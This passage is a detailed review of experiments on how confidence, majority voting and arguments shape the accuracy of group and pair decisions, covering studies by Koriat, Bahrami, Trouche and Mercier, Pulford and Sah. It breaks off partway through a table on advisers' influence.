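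The confidence rule helped practising doctors much less. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) simulated groups of three to nine using the diagnoses of 260 British general practitioners who had worked through nine written cases, and of 30 who had seen actors playing 12 patients. In some conditions a computer suggested possible diagnoses. In every condition, the confidence rule was no more accurate than choosing the most common diagnosis. Confidence was weakly related to accuracy on the written cases and unrelated to it with the actors.

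Blanchard and colleagues suspect that the rating scale was part of the problem, since one doctor's 5 out of 8 may be another's 7, and few doctors ever gave a low rating. Koriat's probability scale and rescaling were meant to reduce these problems. Counting diagnoses also had problems. With the actors and without the computer's help, it lowered accuracy for 5 of the 12 patients, generally those whom individual doctors found hardest.

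Among professional fingerprint examiners too, the majority vote improved accuracy most, followed by the confidence rule and then by following the examiner with the most experience. Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020), in *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, asked 36 professionals and 36 novices whether pairs of prints came from the same finger, on a scale from 1 (sure they differ) to 12 (sure they are the same). If five examiners answer 7, 10, 9, 8 and 1, four think the prints match, but the confidence rule adopts the 1 because nobody else is as sure.

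When a question is deceptive, a majority vote can make novices' answers worse. Tangen and colleagues chose the non-matching pairs by searching a database of about 67 million prints for the closest lookalikes. Novices with unlimited time wrongly called 60% of these pairs a match, and a majority vote among three novices raised this to 79%. Professionals made the same mistake 2.8% of the time alone and never in groups of three. In this condition, novices did better with the confidence rule than with voting, but the evidence is thin because only three novices judged each pair without a time limit.

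These three studies compared the most confident member's answer with a plain vote. None tested the confidence-weighted vote, though the general practitioners' ratings probably weren't good enough for weighting to help much.

### Estimates given as a range

Many questions ask for a quantity, such as the year a philosopher was born, and people can answer with a range and a probability that the range contains the true value. Confidence then means something different, because anyone can be sure of a wide enough range. Lyon, Fidler and Burgman (2012), in *Judgement Swapping and Aggregation*, give the example of someone who is 90% confident that Barack Obama was born between 2000 BC and AD 2000.

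Lyon and colleagues asked 22 philosophy students and academics to give 30 ranges meant to contain the true values. On average, a person's ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, though average confidence was about 67%. The most confident person's range contained the truth 70% of the time. But when the researchers scored the midpoint of each range as a best guess, the most confident person's error was about two-thirds larger than a typical individual's and more than twice that of the average of everyone's ranges. Slating, or taking the most confident person's answer, favored ranges that were likely to contain the truth, but such ranges often have poor midpoints.

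Dividing confidence by the width of the range favors people who are both sure and precise. This reduced the error to the level of averaging, but the chosen ranges now contained the truth only 17% of the time. Lyon and colleagues also had participants rate ranges that someone else had given. These outside ratings were overconfident by 9 points on average instead of 24. Picking the range that an outsider rated highest raised the share containing the truth to 87% but barely improved the midpoints.

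These figures are rough, since they come from 22 people and 30 questions, but a later meta-analysis had similar results. Lyon, Wintle and Burgman (2015), in *Collective wisdom*, compared ways to combine such ranges and got the most accurate estimates by removing outliers and averaging the rest. More complicated methods that used people's confidence and precision were no more accurate. Other information about the experts may still help. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) weighted experts' estimates by factors such as their prior knowledge, reasoning and openness to changing their minds. Most of these methods were about equally accurate, and most were more accurate than a simple average or median.

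## What happens when people discuss: experiments with real groups

Koriat's simulations can't show how people use each other's confidence when they have to agree, because the virtual pairs never met. The 2010 experiment that prompted the simulations, by Bahrami and colleagues, used real pairs. Partners had to decide which of two displays contained a striped patch with higher contrast than the rest, a task Koriat later borrowed. They sat at separate screens in a dark room and, according to *Joint perceptual decision-making*, a later paper about the experiment, saw each display for 85 milliseconds. Each person first chose alone. If they agreed, the next trial began. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and settled on a joint answer.

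When two partners saw about equally well, they were more accurate together than the better partner was alone. When one saw much less well than the other, the pair was less accurate than the better partner alone.

### Why unequal partners hold each other back

Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, trace the failure to what partners manage to tell each other. In their model, a person's impression of the difference in contrast is the true difference plus random error. The typical size of the error is 1/*s*, where *s* is the person's sensitivity, so sharp-eyed people make smaller errors. People express their confidence as their impression divided by the typical size of their errors. A partner who hears "fairly sure" therefore can't tell whether the speaker is sharp-eyed and saw a small difference or is poor-sighted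 and thinks they saw a large one.

If the pair follows whoever reports the larger ratio, its sensitivity works out as

(*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

If the partners could pass on their impressions and the reliability of those impressions separately, they could reach

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²).

When the partners are equally good, both formulas make the pair 1.41 times as sensitive as either person. But if the weaker partner has only 30% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair has 92% of the stronger one's sensitivity under the first formula and 104% under the second. Under the first formula, the pair does worse than its stronger member whenever the weaker one has less than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity, while under the second it never does worse. The unequal pairs in the experiment did much worse than the second formula predicts, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from the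 first formula's predictions.

### Slating against real decisions

If partners mostly just compare how sure they are, a computer could make the comparison for them. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested this with 29 pairs of male friends, who did 256 trials of the same visual task. Each partner marked an answer and one of five levels of confidence, and the computer then showed them both sets of marks. When they disagreed, the computer picked one of them at random to decide for the pair. Fifteen of the pairs could talk before that decision, while the other 14 could only see the marks.

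Slating beat the better partner only in pairs where the weaker one had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity. This threshold is higher than the formula's 41%, probably because people's confidence ratings are only a rough guide to how good their evidence is. Partners' joint decisions were no better than slating when the two were nearly equal, with a sensitivity ratio above 0.8, but were better than slating when they were less equal. Bang and colleagues also tried taking the faster partner's answer, since people tend to answer quickly when they are sure, but this beat the better partner in only five pairs.

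The unequal pairs seem to have done better than slating because they learned whose confidence to trust. Pairs tended to side with the partner whose confidence had the better resolution, which accounted for about 30% of the variation between pairs in whose answer they followed. They had a good chance to learn this because they found out after every trial whether they had been right. However, Bang and colleagues note that pairs in an earlier study came to outperform their better member without this feedback, though more slowly.

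Talking made no significant difference on any of the experiment's measures. With only about 15 pairs in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, it makes sense that talking would add little here, because two people who have each seen striped patches for a fraction of a second have little to tell each other except how sure they are.

### Discussing questions that mislead most people

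Koriat's 2015 experiments gave people more to talk about than the two earlier experiments did and, unlike them, separated consensually correct questions from deceptive ones. In the first, 40 pairs of students judged which of two irregular lines was longer. Koriat chose eight consensually correct line pairs, which most people had judged correctly in an earlier study, and eight deceptive ones, which most people had judged wrongly. The students answered alone and rated their confidence, then discussed the question, tried to persuade each other if necessary, and gave a joint answer. Each student then privately rated their confidence in the joint answer. The lines stayed available throughout, and there was no time limit.

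Participants talked for about 6 seconds when they already agreed and 73 seconds when they did not. They pointed at features of the lines and gave reasons, such as one line having more segments than the other.

In the second experiment, another 40 pairs judged statements about geography as true or false. The deceptive ones included "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". This is false, but people tend to think of South America as lying directly below North America, when most of it is further east. The students judged the full set alone, then in pairs, then alone again. Koriat had picked nine statements as deceptive but dropped two from the analysis because most of these students got them right.

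| Questions | Right when alone | Right as a pair | Right when alone again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines, consensually correct | 81.9% | 86.3% | not tested |
| Lines, deceptive | 33.4% | 28.1% | not tested |
| Geography, consensually correct | 79.5% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| Geography, deceptive | 34.1% | 21.1% | 25.7% |

(The joint scores for lines are calculated from Koriat's averages.)

Discussion improved accuracy on the questions most people get right and reduced it on the ones most people get wrong. Over all questions, it made no reliable difference. Joint accuracy was 57.2% on lines, compared with 57.7% for individuals, and 66.2% on geography, compared with 64.4%.

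The overall result depends heavily on Koriat's choice of questions, since half of the line questions and a third of the geography statements were deceptive. If only one question in ten were deceptive, the same gains and losses would put pairs about 3 points ahead of the average individual on lines and 7 points ahead on geography. That is probably closer to what people gain from talking things over in ordinary life. But the average individual is an easy standard to beat, and even on the consensually correct questions, pairs did only about as well as their better member (87.5% against 86.5% across the two experiments).

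Discussion also made people more confident, whether or not it made them more accurate. When pairs got deceptive items wrong, average confidence rose from 72% before the discussion to 80% after it for lines, and from 80% to 84% for geography statements. When the students answered the deceptive geography statements alone for the last time, they were right less often than at the start, but their average confidence had risen from 80% to 85%.

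In the line experiment, confidence rose from 72% to 76% after discussion, even when partners had disagreed at first. The partner whose answer prevailed finished at 81%, and the one who gave way at 72%.

Agreement raised confidence more, from 75% to 83%. Two partners who agree, each 75% sure, should be 90% sure if their evidence is separate, but these partners were looking at the same lines and were open to the same illusions. On the line questions where partners agreed from the start, they were right only about 61% of the time (calculated from Koriat's figures). Koriat suggests that people treat another person's agreement like a further clue of their own. If so, they gain confidence from it even when the other person has been misled in the same way.

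### Why discussion went further than slating

Koriat applied slating to the answers his students gave before they talked, to show how much of the effect of discussion their confidence could explain. The figures below combine the two experiments.

| Questions | Average member | Surer member's answer | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consensually correct | 80.7% | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| Deceptive | 33.8% | 30.8% | 24.6% |

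Slating changed accuracy in the same direction as discussion, but by much less. On deceptive questions, slating lowered accuracy by 3 points and discussion lowered it by 9.

The gap is larger than it looks because real pairs often didn't follow the surer member. When partners disagreed, they adopted the surer one's answer 58% of the time on lines and 65% on geography, excluding ties. If a pair follows the surer member with probability *q*, regardless of who is right, its gain or loss is 2*q* − 1 times that of slating. At *q* = 60%, that is a fifth of the effect of slating, or a loss of about 0.6 points on the deceptive questions. So the students' confidence ratings from before they talked, taken alone, explain very little of the 9-point loss.

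In the line experiment, partners who agreed at the start never changed their answer, so any difference between joint and individual accuracy must come from the 214 disagreements. Koriat's averages imply that pairs settled on the popular answer, the one most students gave, in 138 of these (64%), somewhat more often than they settled on the more confident member's answer.

Koriat's explanation, which the self-consistency model had led him to expect, is that the partners' arguments also favoured the popular answer. In the three-clue example, where 70% of the clues favour one answer, two people who pool their six clues and go with the majority reach the favoured answer 83.7% of the time. Slating gives the same rate, because the surer person is the one whose clues are more one-sided. Discussion can raise this rate only if people's confidence ratings are a poor summary of their clues or if talking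 brings new clues to mind. If it brings up four more, the rate rises to about 90%. On a deceptive question, where the favoured answer is wrong, the pair would then be right only about one time in ten.

This explanation fits the results, but Koriat did not observe it directly. He recorded some of the conversations but reported no analysis of what people said. People may have changed their minds simply because they spent longer on the question. Partners who disagreed about two lines discussed them for nearly three times as long as they had spent deciding alone, and nobody in the experiment spent that extra time thinking alone. In the geography experiment, partners who had given the same answer alone switched to the opposite one about 10% of the time. Koriat acknowledges that some of these changes could have happened without discussion, since people often answer differently when they see a question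 again, but he points out that in his earlier studies such changes did not make people systematically more or less accurate.

### What else gives a member influence

In larger groups, members have to weigh one person's confidence against the number of people who disagree. Meyen and colleagues set out the best way to weigh votes by confidence and also tested whether real groups vote that way. Seven groups of three students each made 12 decisions on the coloured-disc task, in which each member saw separate evidence about whether a coin was fair or biased. In half of the decisions, one member had strong evidence and the other two had weak evidence for the opposite answer, so the group should have followed the one member.

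The real groups were right 76.2% of the time, as often as a vote weighted by their members' confidence ratings. An ordinary majority vote would have been right 66.7% of the time, so the groups made good use of their members' confidence.

They still seem to have treated members somewhat too equally. Meyen and colleagues measured this by raising each member's weight to a power, where 1 gives the ideal weighting and 0 gives everyone an equal vote. The groups averaged 0.67. With ideal weights, two people can overrule a colleague who is 76% sure only if each is more than 64% sure. With a power of 0.67, just over 60% is enough. Other researchers had reported the same tendency and called it the equality bias.

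The evidence for it here is thin. It comes from 84 decisions, and a model that assumed ideal weights fitted the data about as well once Meyen and colleagues accounted for its greater simplicity. There is much stronger evidence that groups paid attention to confidence at all.

Meyen and colleagues' groups also ended up less sure than they should have been, given their members' ratings, while Koriat's pairs became surer even when they were wrong. Koriat's partners shared the same evidence, while each member of Meyen and colleagues' groups had their own. People may become moderately surer when others agree with them, without adjusting much for whether the others know anything new. That would make them too cautious when the evidence is independent and too sure when it is shared. The experiments also differ in other ways. For example, the one with the coins offered a cash reward for accurate group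 confidence.

Two people working together may also move towards similar levels of stated confidence. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) describes this proposal by Bang and others, who call it confidence matching. In their experiment, people answered alone and then saw their partner's answer and confidence on the screen.

Matching stops someone who always sounds sure, like Tom in the invented example, from winning arguments he should lose. But a partner who is much better at the task ought to sound surer on average, and both matching and the rescaling used in slating hide that difference. In Bang and colleagues' 2014 data, rescaling made slating slightly more accurate for partners of similar ability and slightly less accurate for those whose sensitivities differed by more than about 40%.

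Partners can also match the words they use to express confidence. According to Bang and colleagues, Fusaroli and others analysed the conversations in the 2010 experiment and found that pairs gained more from working together when both partners used the same family of expressions, such as "very sure" and "slightly sure", than when one talked about being sure and the other about knowing.

Confidence can sway a group even when nobody speaks. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people saw four blurred patches, one of them tilted differently from the others. Each member privately chose a patch and rated their confidence. The group then decided by sliding their fingers across a shared touchscreen until everyone had reached the same target. Cardboard screens hid everything but their arms.

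The more confident someone was, the more likely the group was to choose their answer, and people who moved faster in the first second also had more influence. Groups were right about 11 percentage points more often than their average member, but about 5 points less often than their best member. Only 11 of the 44 groups beat their best member. Unlike Bahrami and colleagues, Coucke and colleagues found no sign that groups whose members were more alike in accuracy gained more from working together.

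Confidence mattered less in larger groups, especially for members who were wrong. In groups of three, a two-person majority's answer prevailed on 46% of trials and a single member's on 35%. In groups of four, a majority and a single member each prevailed on about 24%, and two members prevailed on 48%. Single members who prevailed may not have faced a majority, because with four possible answers, three people can each choose a different one. Decisions led by fewer people took longer.

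Some people have influence because they know more, and the effect of knowledge can be hard to separate from that of confidence. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105 pairs of Australian students, mostly strangers, who took five tests alone and together. Pairs scored higher and were more confident than individuals on all five. On 11 two-choice questions about Australian geography, accuracy rose from 71% to 75% and average confidence rose from 73% to 77%.

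In three of the other tests, Blanchard and colleagues found that a pair's score depended about as much on how confident its members were when working alone as on how well they reasoned. Pairs whose members were good at reading emotions in faces also tended to do better. About a third of the pairs did much better together than their members' individual scores suggested. Partners in these pairs shared the talking less equally than partners in the weakest pairs. The researchers suggest that the more knowledgeable partner may have been taking the lead.

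Blanchard and colleagues did not separate deceptive questions from the others, so their averages can't show whether discussion hurt on some of them. The four-point gain on geography is what one would expect if discussion helped on most questions and hurt on a few. The gain was much larger, from 48% to 70%, on short number puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. Anyone who sees the right answer to such a puzzle can prove it with simple arithmetic, but nobody can prove the shape of South America that way without a map. This difference may explain why the puzzle result looks like the opposite of Koriat's.

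According to Koriat, *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (Zarnoth and Sniezek, 1997) found that more confident members had more influence over their group's decision, even on tasks with provable answers. Aramovich and Larson later reported that confidence gave members more influence than could be explained by their being right more often.

### How much does confidence decide?

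Every study that measured it found that more confident members have more influence, but the studies differ on how much. In Bang and colleagues' experiment, partners of nearly equal ability did exactly as well as slating, which takes the more confident partner's answer each time, as would be expected if confidence alone decided their choices. Koriat's pairs followed the more confident partner only slightly more than half the time. Medical students studied by Hautz and colleagues (2015) made better diagnoses in pairs than alone, but Koriat reports that slating their individual diagnoses did not improve accuracy.

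The results disagree partly because the researchers measured influence differently. Bang and colleagues compared the accuracy of joint decisions with that of slating, but two methods can be equally accurate while choosing different answers on many trials. Koriat counted how often the surer partner prevailed. On his scale from 50 to 100, someone who is 71% sure counts as surer than someone who is 70% sure, a difference nobody could be expected to notice in conversation. Including such cases pulls the figure towards 50%. A fairer test would measure whether the surer partner prevails more often as the gap in confidence grows, which is closer to what Meyen and colleagues and Coucke and colleagues did.

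The two studies also differed in what partners knew about each other's confidence. Bang and colleagues showed both partners both confidence marks on every trial. Koriat's students rated their confidence on their own screens, so their partners could judge it only from what they said and how they said it. Someone who gave a high rating may have spoken hesitantly, and someone who gave a lower one may have sounded certain. Listeners respond to expressed confidence, so Koriat's 58% and 65% probably underestimate its influence.

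The tasks also differed. When people have only a fleeting impression, confidence is nearly all they can exchange, and a rule that uses only confidence can do as well as they do. When the lines are still on the screen, or the question is about a map that both partners partly remember, people can offer reasons, and those reasons can outweigh a modest difference in confidence. Bang and colleagues' pairs also had 256 trials with feedback in which to learn about each other, while Koriat's had 16 or 23 questions.

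When two people disagree, neither side is larger, so they have only confidence and arguments to go on. Groups of three or four can also go with the larger side. This may be why confidence had a weaker effect in Coucke and colleagues' larger groups, and why the groups of three in Meyen and colleagues' experiment gave their most confident member slightly less weight than is mathematically optimal. The experiments with three or four members did not include questions that Koriat would call deceptive, and he tested only pairs. He expects larger groups to amplify popular answers even more than pairs do, because there is more social pressure to conform. The results from groups of three and four don't contradict this, since the larger side will usually favor the popular answer.

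## When a good argument beats a confident member: problems with provable answers

Koriat's pairs got worse at deceptive questions when they talked, but talking helps a great deal on some other questions that mislead most people. In one such question, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are yes, no and "cannot be determined".

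Most people choose "cannot be determined" because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes, whether or not she is married. If she is, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

Puzzles like this are demonstrable tasks, meaning that someone who has the right answer can prove it to someone who doesn't. The listener can check each step of the argument about Linda without trusting the speaker. In many experiments with such tasks, a group adopts the right answer if even one member has understood it, a pattern that psychologists call "truth wins". In a 1998 study by Moshman and Geil, 10% to 20% of people working alone solved a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 70% to 80% of those who discussed it in small groups.

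These results are the best evidence against the view that the most confident member determines the group's answer, but they are not decisive, because people who solve a puzzle may also be the most confident in their answers. When Zarnoth and Sniezek gave pairs easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was right in 24 pairs, and all 24 adopted that partner's answer. The more confident partner was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those adopted the wrong answer. Some of the less confident partners may have been wrong too, so the seven pairs did not necessarily choose confidence over a sound argument.

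Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the effects of arguments and confidence. They chose problems on which arguments were most likely to matter. They also excluded lucky guesses, because someone who guesses correctly has no argument to offer and probably feels unsure. Counting that person as a correct member whom the group ignored would make confidence look more influential than it is.

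### Changing people's minds with a printed argument

In the first experiment, 42 students in Paris each solved three short number puzzles. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After each answer, the students read a printed argument that someone else had given earlier. It contained no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess", and the students could not hear a tone of voice. Students who started with the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases, while those who started with the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35.

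The second experiment used the puzzle about Linda. Of 215 people recruited online, only 19 gave the right answer with a sound reason, while 166 said "cannot be determined" for the usual reason. Trouche and colleagues then gave each person an argument against their own answer to read. None of the 19 changed their minds, but 65 of the 166 did (39%), and 62 of those could then explain correctly why the answer was yes.

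Being sure did not make people harder to persuade. Among those who started out wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common confidence rating among all those who started out wrong, chosen by 35%, was the top of the nine-step scale, "as confident as in the things I'm most confident about".

Three follow-up tests with 204 new people ruled out other explanations. In one, people saw arguments for both answers, and 42% of those who had been wrong switched to the right one. Another asked whether a married person was looking at another married person, which made "cannot be determined" the correct answer. The argument for "yes" used the same words as before but was no longer valid, and it persuaded only one of 26 people. In the last test, the researchers used five arguments chosen at random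 from those earlier participants had written, in case the one they had picked before was unusually good, and 49% of those who had been wrong switched.

The confidence ratings also fit poorly with the consensuality principle, under which people who give the popular answer should be more confident. In the main experiment, people with the right answer were 85% confident on average, and people with the popular wrong answer were 75% confident. The difference was not statistically reliable, with only 19 people in one of the groups, but people with the right answer were also more confident on average in all the later experiments. A likely reason is that people who have found a proof know they have one, whereas someone who remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia has only that memory to rely on.

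### Groups in which the right answer starts out as a minority

People can't question a printed argument, and about half of those who read one kept their wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues therefore gave the Linda puzzle to 98 students at the University of Neuchâtel, who answered alone and then formed groups of three to five to agree on an answer. Only 22% of the students in the 22 usable groups had solved the puzzle alone, but 14 of the groups (64%) solved it together.

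Eleven groups had at least one member who had solved the problem alone, and all 11 adopted the right answer. In five of them, a single member persuaded all the others, who had agreed on a wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had a wrong answer. Taking the most confident member's answer would therefore have been right in at most seven of the 22 groups, half as many as reached the right answer through discussion.

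One more group had a correct member but rejected the answer, arguing that widowed people are neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues excluded this group because its members had understood the logic. Even if it had counted as a failure, 11 of 12 groups would still have accepted the right answer.

The fourth experiment involved 151 French schoolchildren aged about 11. One problem asked how long four birds take to circle a mountain if three birds take 30 minutes. Another asked how many books are on a shelf if one book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right. The answer is 76, not 77. The third asked how much a stamp collector makes if he buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The answer is €20, but many people say €10.

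| Problem | Groups with a correct member | Groups that adopted the right answer | Groups whose most confident member was wrong | Of those, groups that adopted the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linda (students) | 11 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Birds and books (children) | 15 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Stamp (children) | 13 | 8 | 7 | 4 |

(All columns count only groups in which someone had solved the problem alone.)

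On the first three problems, a correct member who was not the most confident prevailed in 15 of 16 groups. The sample is small, and 12 of the groups consisted of children, but following the most confident member would have given the wrong answer in all 16.

The members also seem to have learned something rather than just given in. After the discussion, 39% of the Neuchâtel students, working alone, solved two new puzzles of the same type, including one whose answer was "cannot be determined". Children who had heard the right answer from a classmate did about as well on a new version of the problem as children who had heard the experimenter explain it.

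The stamp problem shows the limits of the result. The collector pays €140 and receives €160, which proves that he gains €20. But there is also an argument for the wrong answer, that he gains €10, loses €10 by buying back at a higher price, and gains €10 again. A child who has done the sum correctly may not be able to explain what is wrong with that argument. Trouche and colleagues note that when the problem involves two different objects, the share of undergraduates who give the wrong answer falls from 46% to 12%.

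Confidence may have mattered more here. Of the four groups in which supporters of the right answer were less confident on average than the other members, only one chose that answer, compared with seven of the remaining nine. Johnson and Torcivia found in 1967 that confident but wrong adults often prevailed on a similar problem about a horse trader.

### Weighing reasons instead of deferring

Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber explain these results with their argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge the reasons others give them. In their view, this is why people who do badly alone on what Mercier and Sperber call tricky problems (interview with Boyd, 2018) can still recognise a good argument when they hear one. On this account, listeners weigh the reason itself, and neither their own certainty nor the speaker's decides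 whether they accept it.

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested this in larger groups. They divided 226 students in Lyon into 12 classes of about 19 and gave them the Linda puzzle and the bat-and-ball puzzle. Six classes could discuss their answers with their neighbours, while the other six could only show them. Discussion spread the right answer quickly, even when only 2 of 14 students in one class and 3 of 24 in another had it at first. It did so although the most common confidence rating among students with wrong answers was 10 out of 10. Seeing other students' answers without discussion did not help. One class in which nobody started with the right answer was still wrong after discussion.

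In another of their experiments, people who had got the Linda puzzle wrong learned that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered yes. None changed their minds. When people also read an argument for each answer, 62% switched to yes, and 47% did so even when told that only 5 of the 50 had chosen it. Authority had some effect without an argument, as 39% switched when the experimenters told them the correct answer, but 78% switched when the experimenters also gave the argument.

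*Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (Mercier and colleagues, 2019) supports the same reading. People's confidence in their own answer again made no difference to how they judged a proof against it, but their trust in the source sometimes did, apparently because they thought more about an argument from a source they trusted.

### What a correct minority needs

In 1986, Laughlin and Ellis set out the conditions that make a task demonstrable. The group must share the concepts and have the information needed to solve it. A member with the correct solution must have the ability, motivation and time to show it to the others, who must know enough to recognise that it is correct. The Linda puzzle meets these conditions much better than the claim that Lima is west of Miami, one of Koriat's geography statements.

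| Condition | Linda puzzle | Is Lima west of Miami? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared concepts | Met, apart from the group that worried about widows | Met, since everyone knows what "west" means |
| Enough information | Met, since the puzzle contains all of it | Not met, because nobody has a map |
| A correct member willing and able to show the answer | Met if the member speaks up, as the proof takes two sentences | Not met, because the member can only describe a remembered map |
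| Others able to follow and accept it | Met, since they can check both cases | Partly met, since they understand the claim but can't check it |

The group can't prove whether the geography statement is true because it has no atlas. With one, it could settle the question in seconds, and the most confident member's opinion would no longer matter. Similarly, Koriat points out that his students could have found the longer irregular line with an opisometer, a small wheel for measuring curves on maps, but the experiment did not allow one.

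The man who had lived in Canberra has the information but can't pass it on in a form that others can check. He can only give them a reason to trust him. Mercier and colleagues (2019), in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, found that such reasons are less convincing secondhand. On a perceptual task, most people adopted an expert's answer after seeing for themselves that the expert was good at it, but far fewer did so when they only read a description of the expert's skill.

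Group members can also lack the concepts a problem requires. In 1993, Levin and Druyan found that schoolchildren discussing a physics problem often followed confident classmates who were wrong. Trouche and colleagues reply that the problem depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, which 13-year-olds had probably never met. Sensible arguments for the wrong answer may have persuaded the children, so the result doesn't show that they ignored arguments.

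### Koriat's reply, and the members who keep quiet

Koriat replies that neither of his tasks was of this kind and that truth clearly did not win on them. He also considers whether discussion might make people think more analytically. He had found earlier that working in pairs was the best of several ways to reduce one common error in judging probabilities. But he thinks that more analytical thinking would not make people more accurate in general, and would only strengthen whichever answer their reasons already favoured.

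Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, offer a more direct challenge. Using problems with provable answers, they found evidence that confidence gives members influence beyond what they get from being right. Members who alone had the right answer, but were not very sure of it, tended not to speak up. A group can therefore fail even when one member could have proved the answer, because the others never hear the proof.

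The findings on confidence are limited because they come from a study that asked members what they intended to do. In a second study, Aramovich and Larson watched live groups and found that members demonstrated solutions more often when the group's goal encouraged them to learn. The researchers also suggest that some correct members in multiple-choice experiments are just guessing, which would make confidence look more important than it is.

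The two sets of results are compatible if confidence mostly determines who speaks, and the quality of their argument determines whether they persuade the group. In the Neuchâtel experiment, everyone had to write down a reason before the discussion began, which may have made unsure but correct members more willing to speak than they would be in an ordinary meeting.

### Which questions fall on which side

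An argument should beat confidence when someone in the group has found a short proof that everyone can follow. Many logic puzzles and short sums allow this, including some that nine people in ten get wrong. Questions that require people to recall facts or judge quantities by eye do not, unless people can look up or measure the answer. Nobody can prove in advance how long a project will take, and Koriat also cites studies in which groups made even less realistic plans than individuals and were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project.

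The stamp problem falls in between, because the right answer is provable but the wrong one also has a persuasive argument. None of these experiments tested problems with long proofs. Amir, Amir and colleagues distinguish between how hard a solution is to find and how hard it is to check. The solution to the Linda puzzle is hard to find but easy to check, while a legal argument or a page of statistics may be hard in both ways. If only one member can check it, the others are in much the same position as the people listening to the man from Canberra.

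## How listeners treat confident speakers, before and after an error comes to light

Someone who can't check an argument has to decide how far to trust the person making it. How well a confident speaker does then depends largely on what the listener can learn about the speaker's record. The listener may be unable to learn how often the speaker has been right, may be able to find out by spending money or effort, or may see whether each answer turns out right or wrong.

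### When the listener knows nothing about the speaker's record

In the experiments by Pulford and colleagues, pairs of students made a series of choices and learned how well they had done only at the end. In the first experiment, the partners in each of 28 pairs looked at the same nine photographs and tried to identify a suspect using composite pictures like those the police make from a witness's description. One partner's picture closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none. Partners could describe their pictures but not show them, and after up to two minutes of discussion, each chose a face. They earned 40p each if both chose the right one, 20p each if both chose the same wrong one, and nothing if they chose differently.

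In the second experiment, Pulford and colleagues gave 41 pairs a shape task in which only one partner has a clear match. In the third, 39 pairs did the shape task either face to face or by typing messages from separate rooms. The researchers later used the task to study deception.

| Task | Confidence with strong evidence | Confidence with weak evidence | Pair agreed on the answer the strong evidence pointed to | Pair agreed on another answer |
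| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 69.7% | 57.2% | 60.9% | 31.9% |
| Shapes | 83.9% | 67.7% | 85.8% | 7.9% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 81.9% | 70.7% | 84.8% | 9.6% |

On the remaining trials, the partners chose different answers. Transcripts from the face task show some students comparing how sure they were. One, whose partner said they were 75 to 80% sure, replied, "That's a lot higher than me, so let's go 7."

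Pulford and colleagues think confidence worked better with shapes because people have little to say about a shape's size, whereas they can spend two minutes discussing ears and hairstyles. But the shape task was also easier. In pilot studies, people working alone with strong evidence found the right face 73% of the time and the right shape 90.5% of the time. Relative to those figures, pairs were about 83% as accurate on faces and about 95% as accurate on shapes, a much smaller difference than the one in the table. Many of the wrong faces that pairs agreed on were probably the better-informed partner's own mistakes.

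The pilot studies are also evidence against a simple rule for how much more confident a speaker must be to persuade a partner. With faces, the better-informed partner was noticeably less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence was below about 25 points. With shapes, the better-informed partner nearly always prevailed, even though the gap was only about 12 to 16 points.

In the third experiment, pairs who typed without seeing or hearing each other did as well as pairs who talked face to face. The conversations were very short, and many messages gave only an answer. The better-informed partner usually proposed an answer first, and people who proposed first more often were more persuasive, whether their evidence was strong or weak. Students who rated themselves as more dominant were also more persuasive, but only when their evidence was weak. A listener who defers to whoever answers first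 will therefore sometimes defer to someone who is forceful but has weak evidence.

These experiments varied what people knew, and confidence rose with knowledge, so they don't show what happens when a speaker is sure without good reason. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this by inventing advisers whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They then received an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could revise their own. The estimates were in ten-pound bands from 90 to 230 pounds, and greater accuracy earned participants more lottery tickets.

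Some advisers were about 95% sure on average and others about 30%, which is still far above chance with 14 bands to choose from. In each group, half the advisers were right every time and half were wrong every time, by two to four bands. In the second of two studies, which had 377 participants, some people never learned whether the adviser was right, some could pay to find out, and some found out for free after each photograph.

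Sah and colleagues measured an adviser's influence by how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the adviser's, as a share of the distance between the two. For example, a participant who first estimates 150 pounds, hears the adviser say 170 and settles on 164 has moved 0.7 of the way.

| What participants could learn about the adviser | Influence of very confident advisers | Influence of unsure advisers |
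| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.60 |
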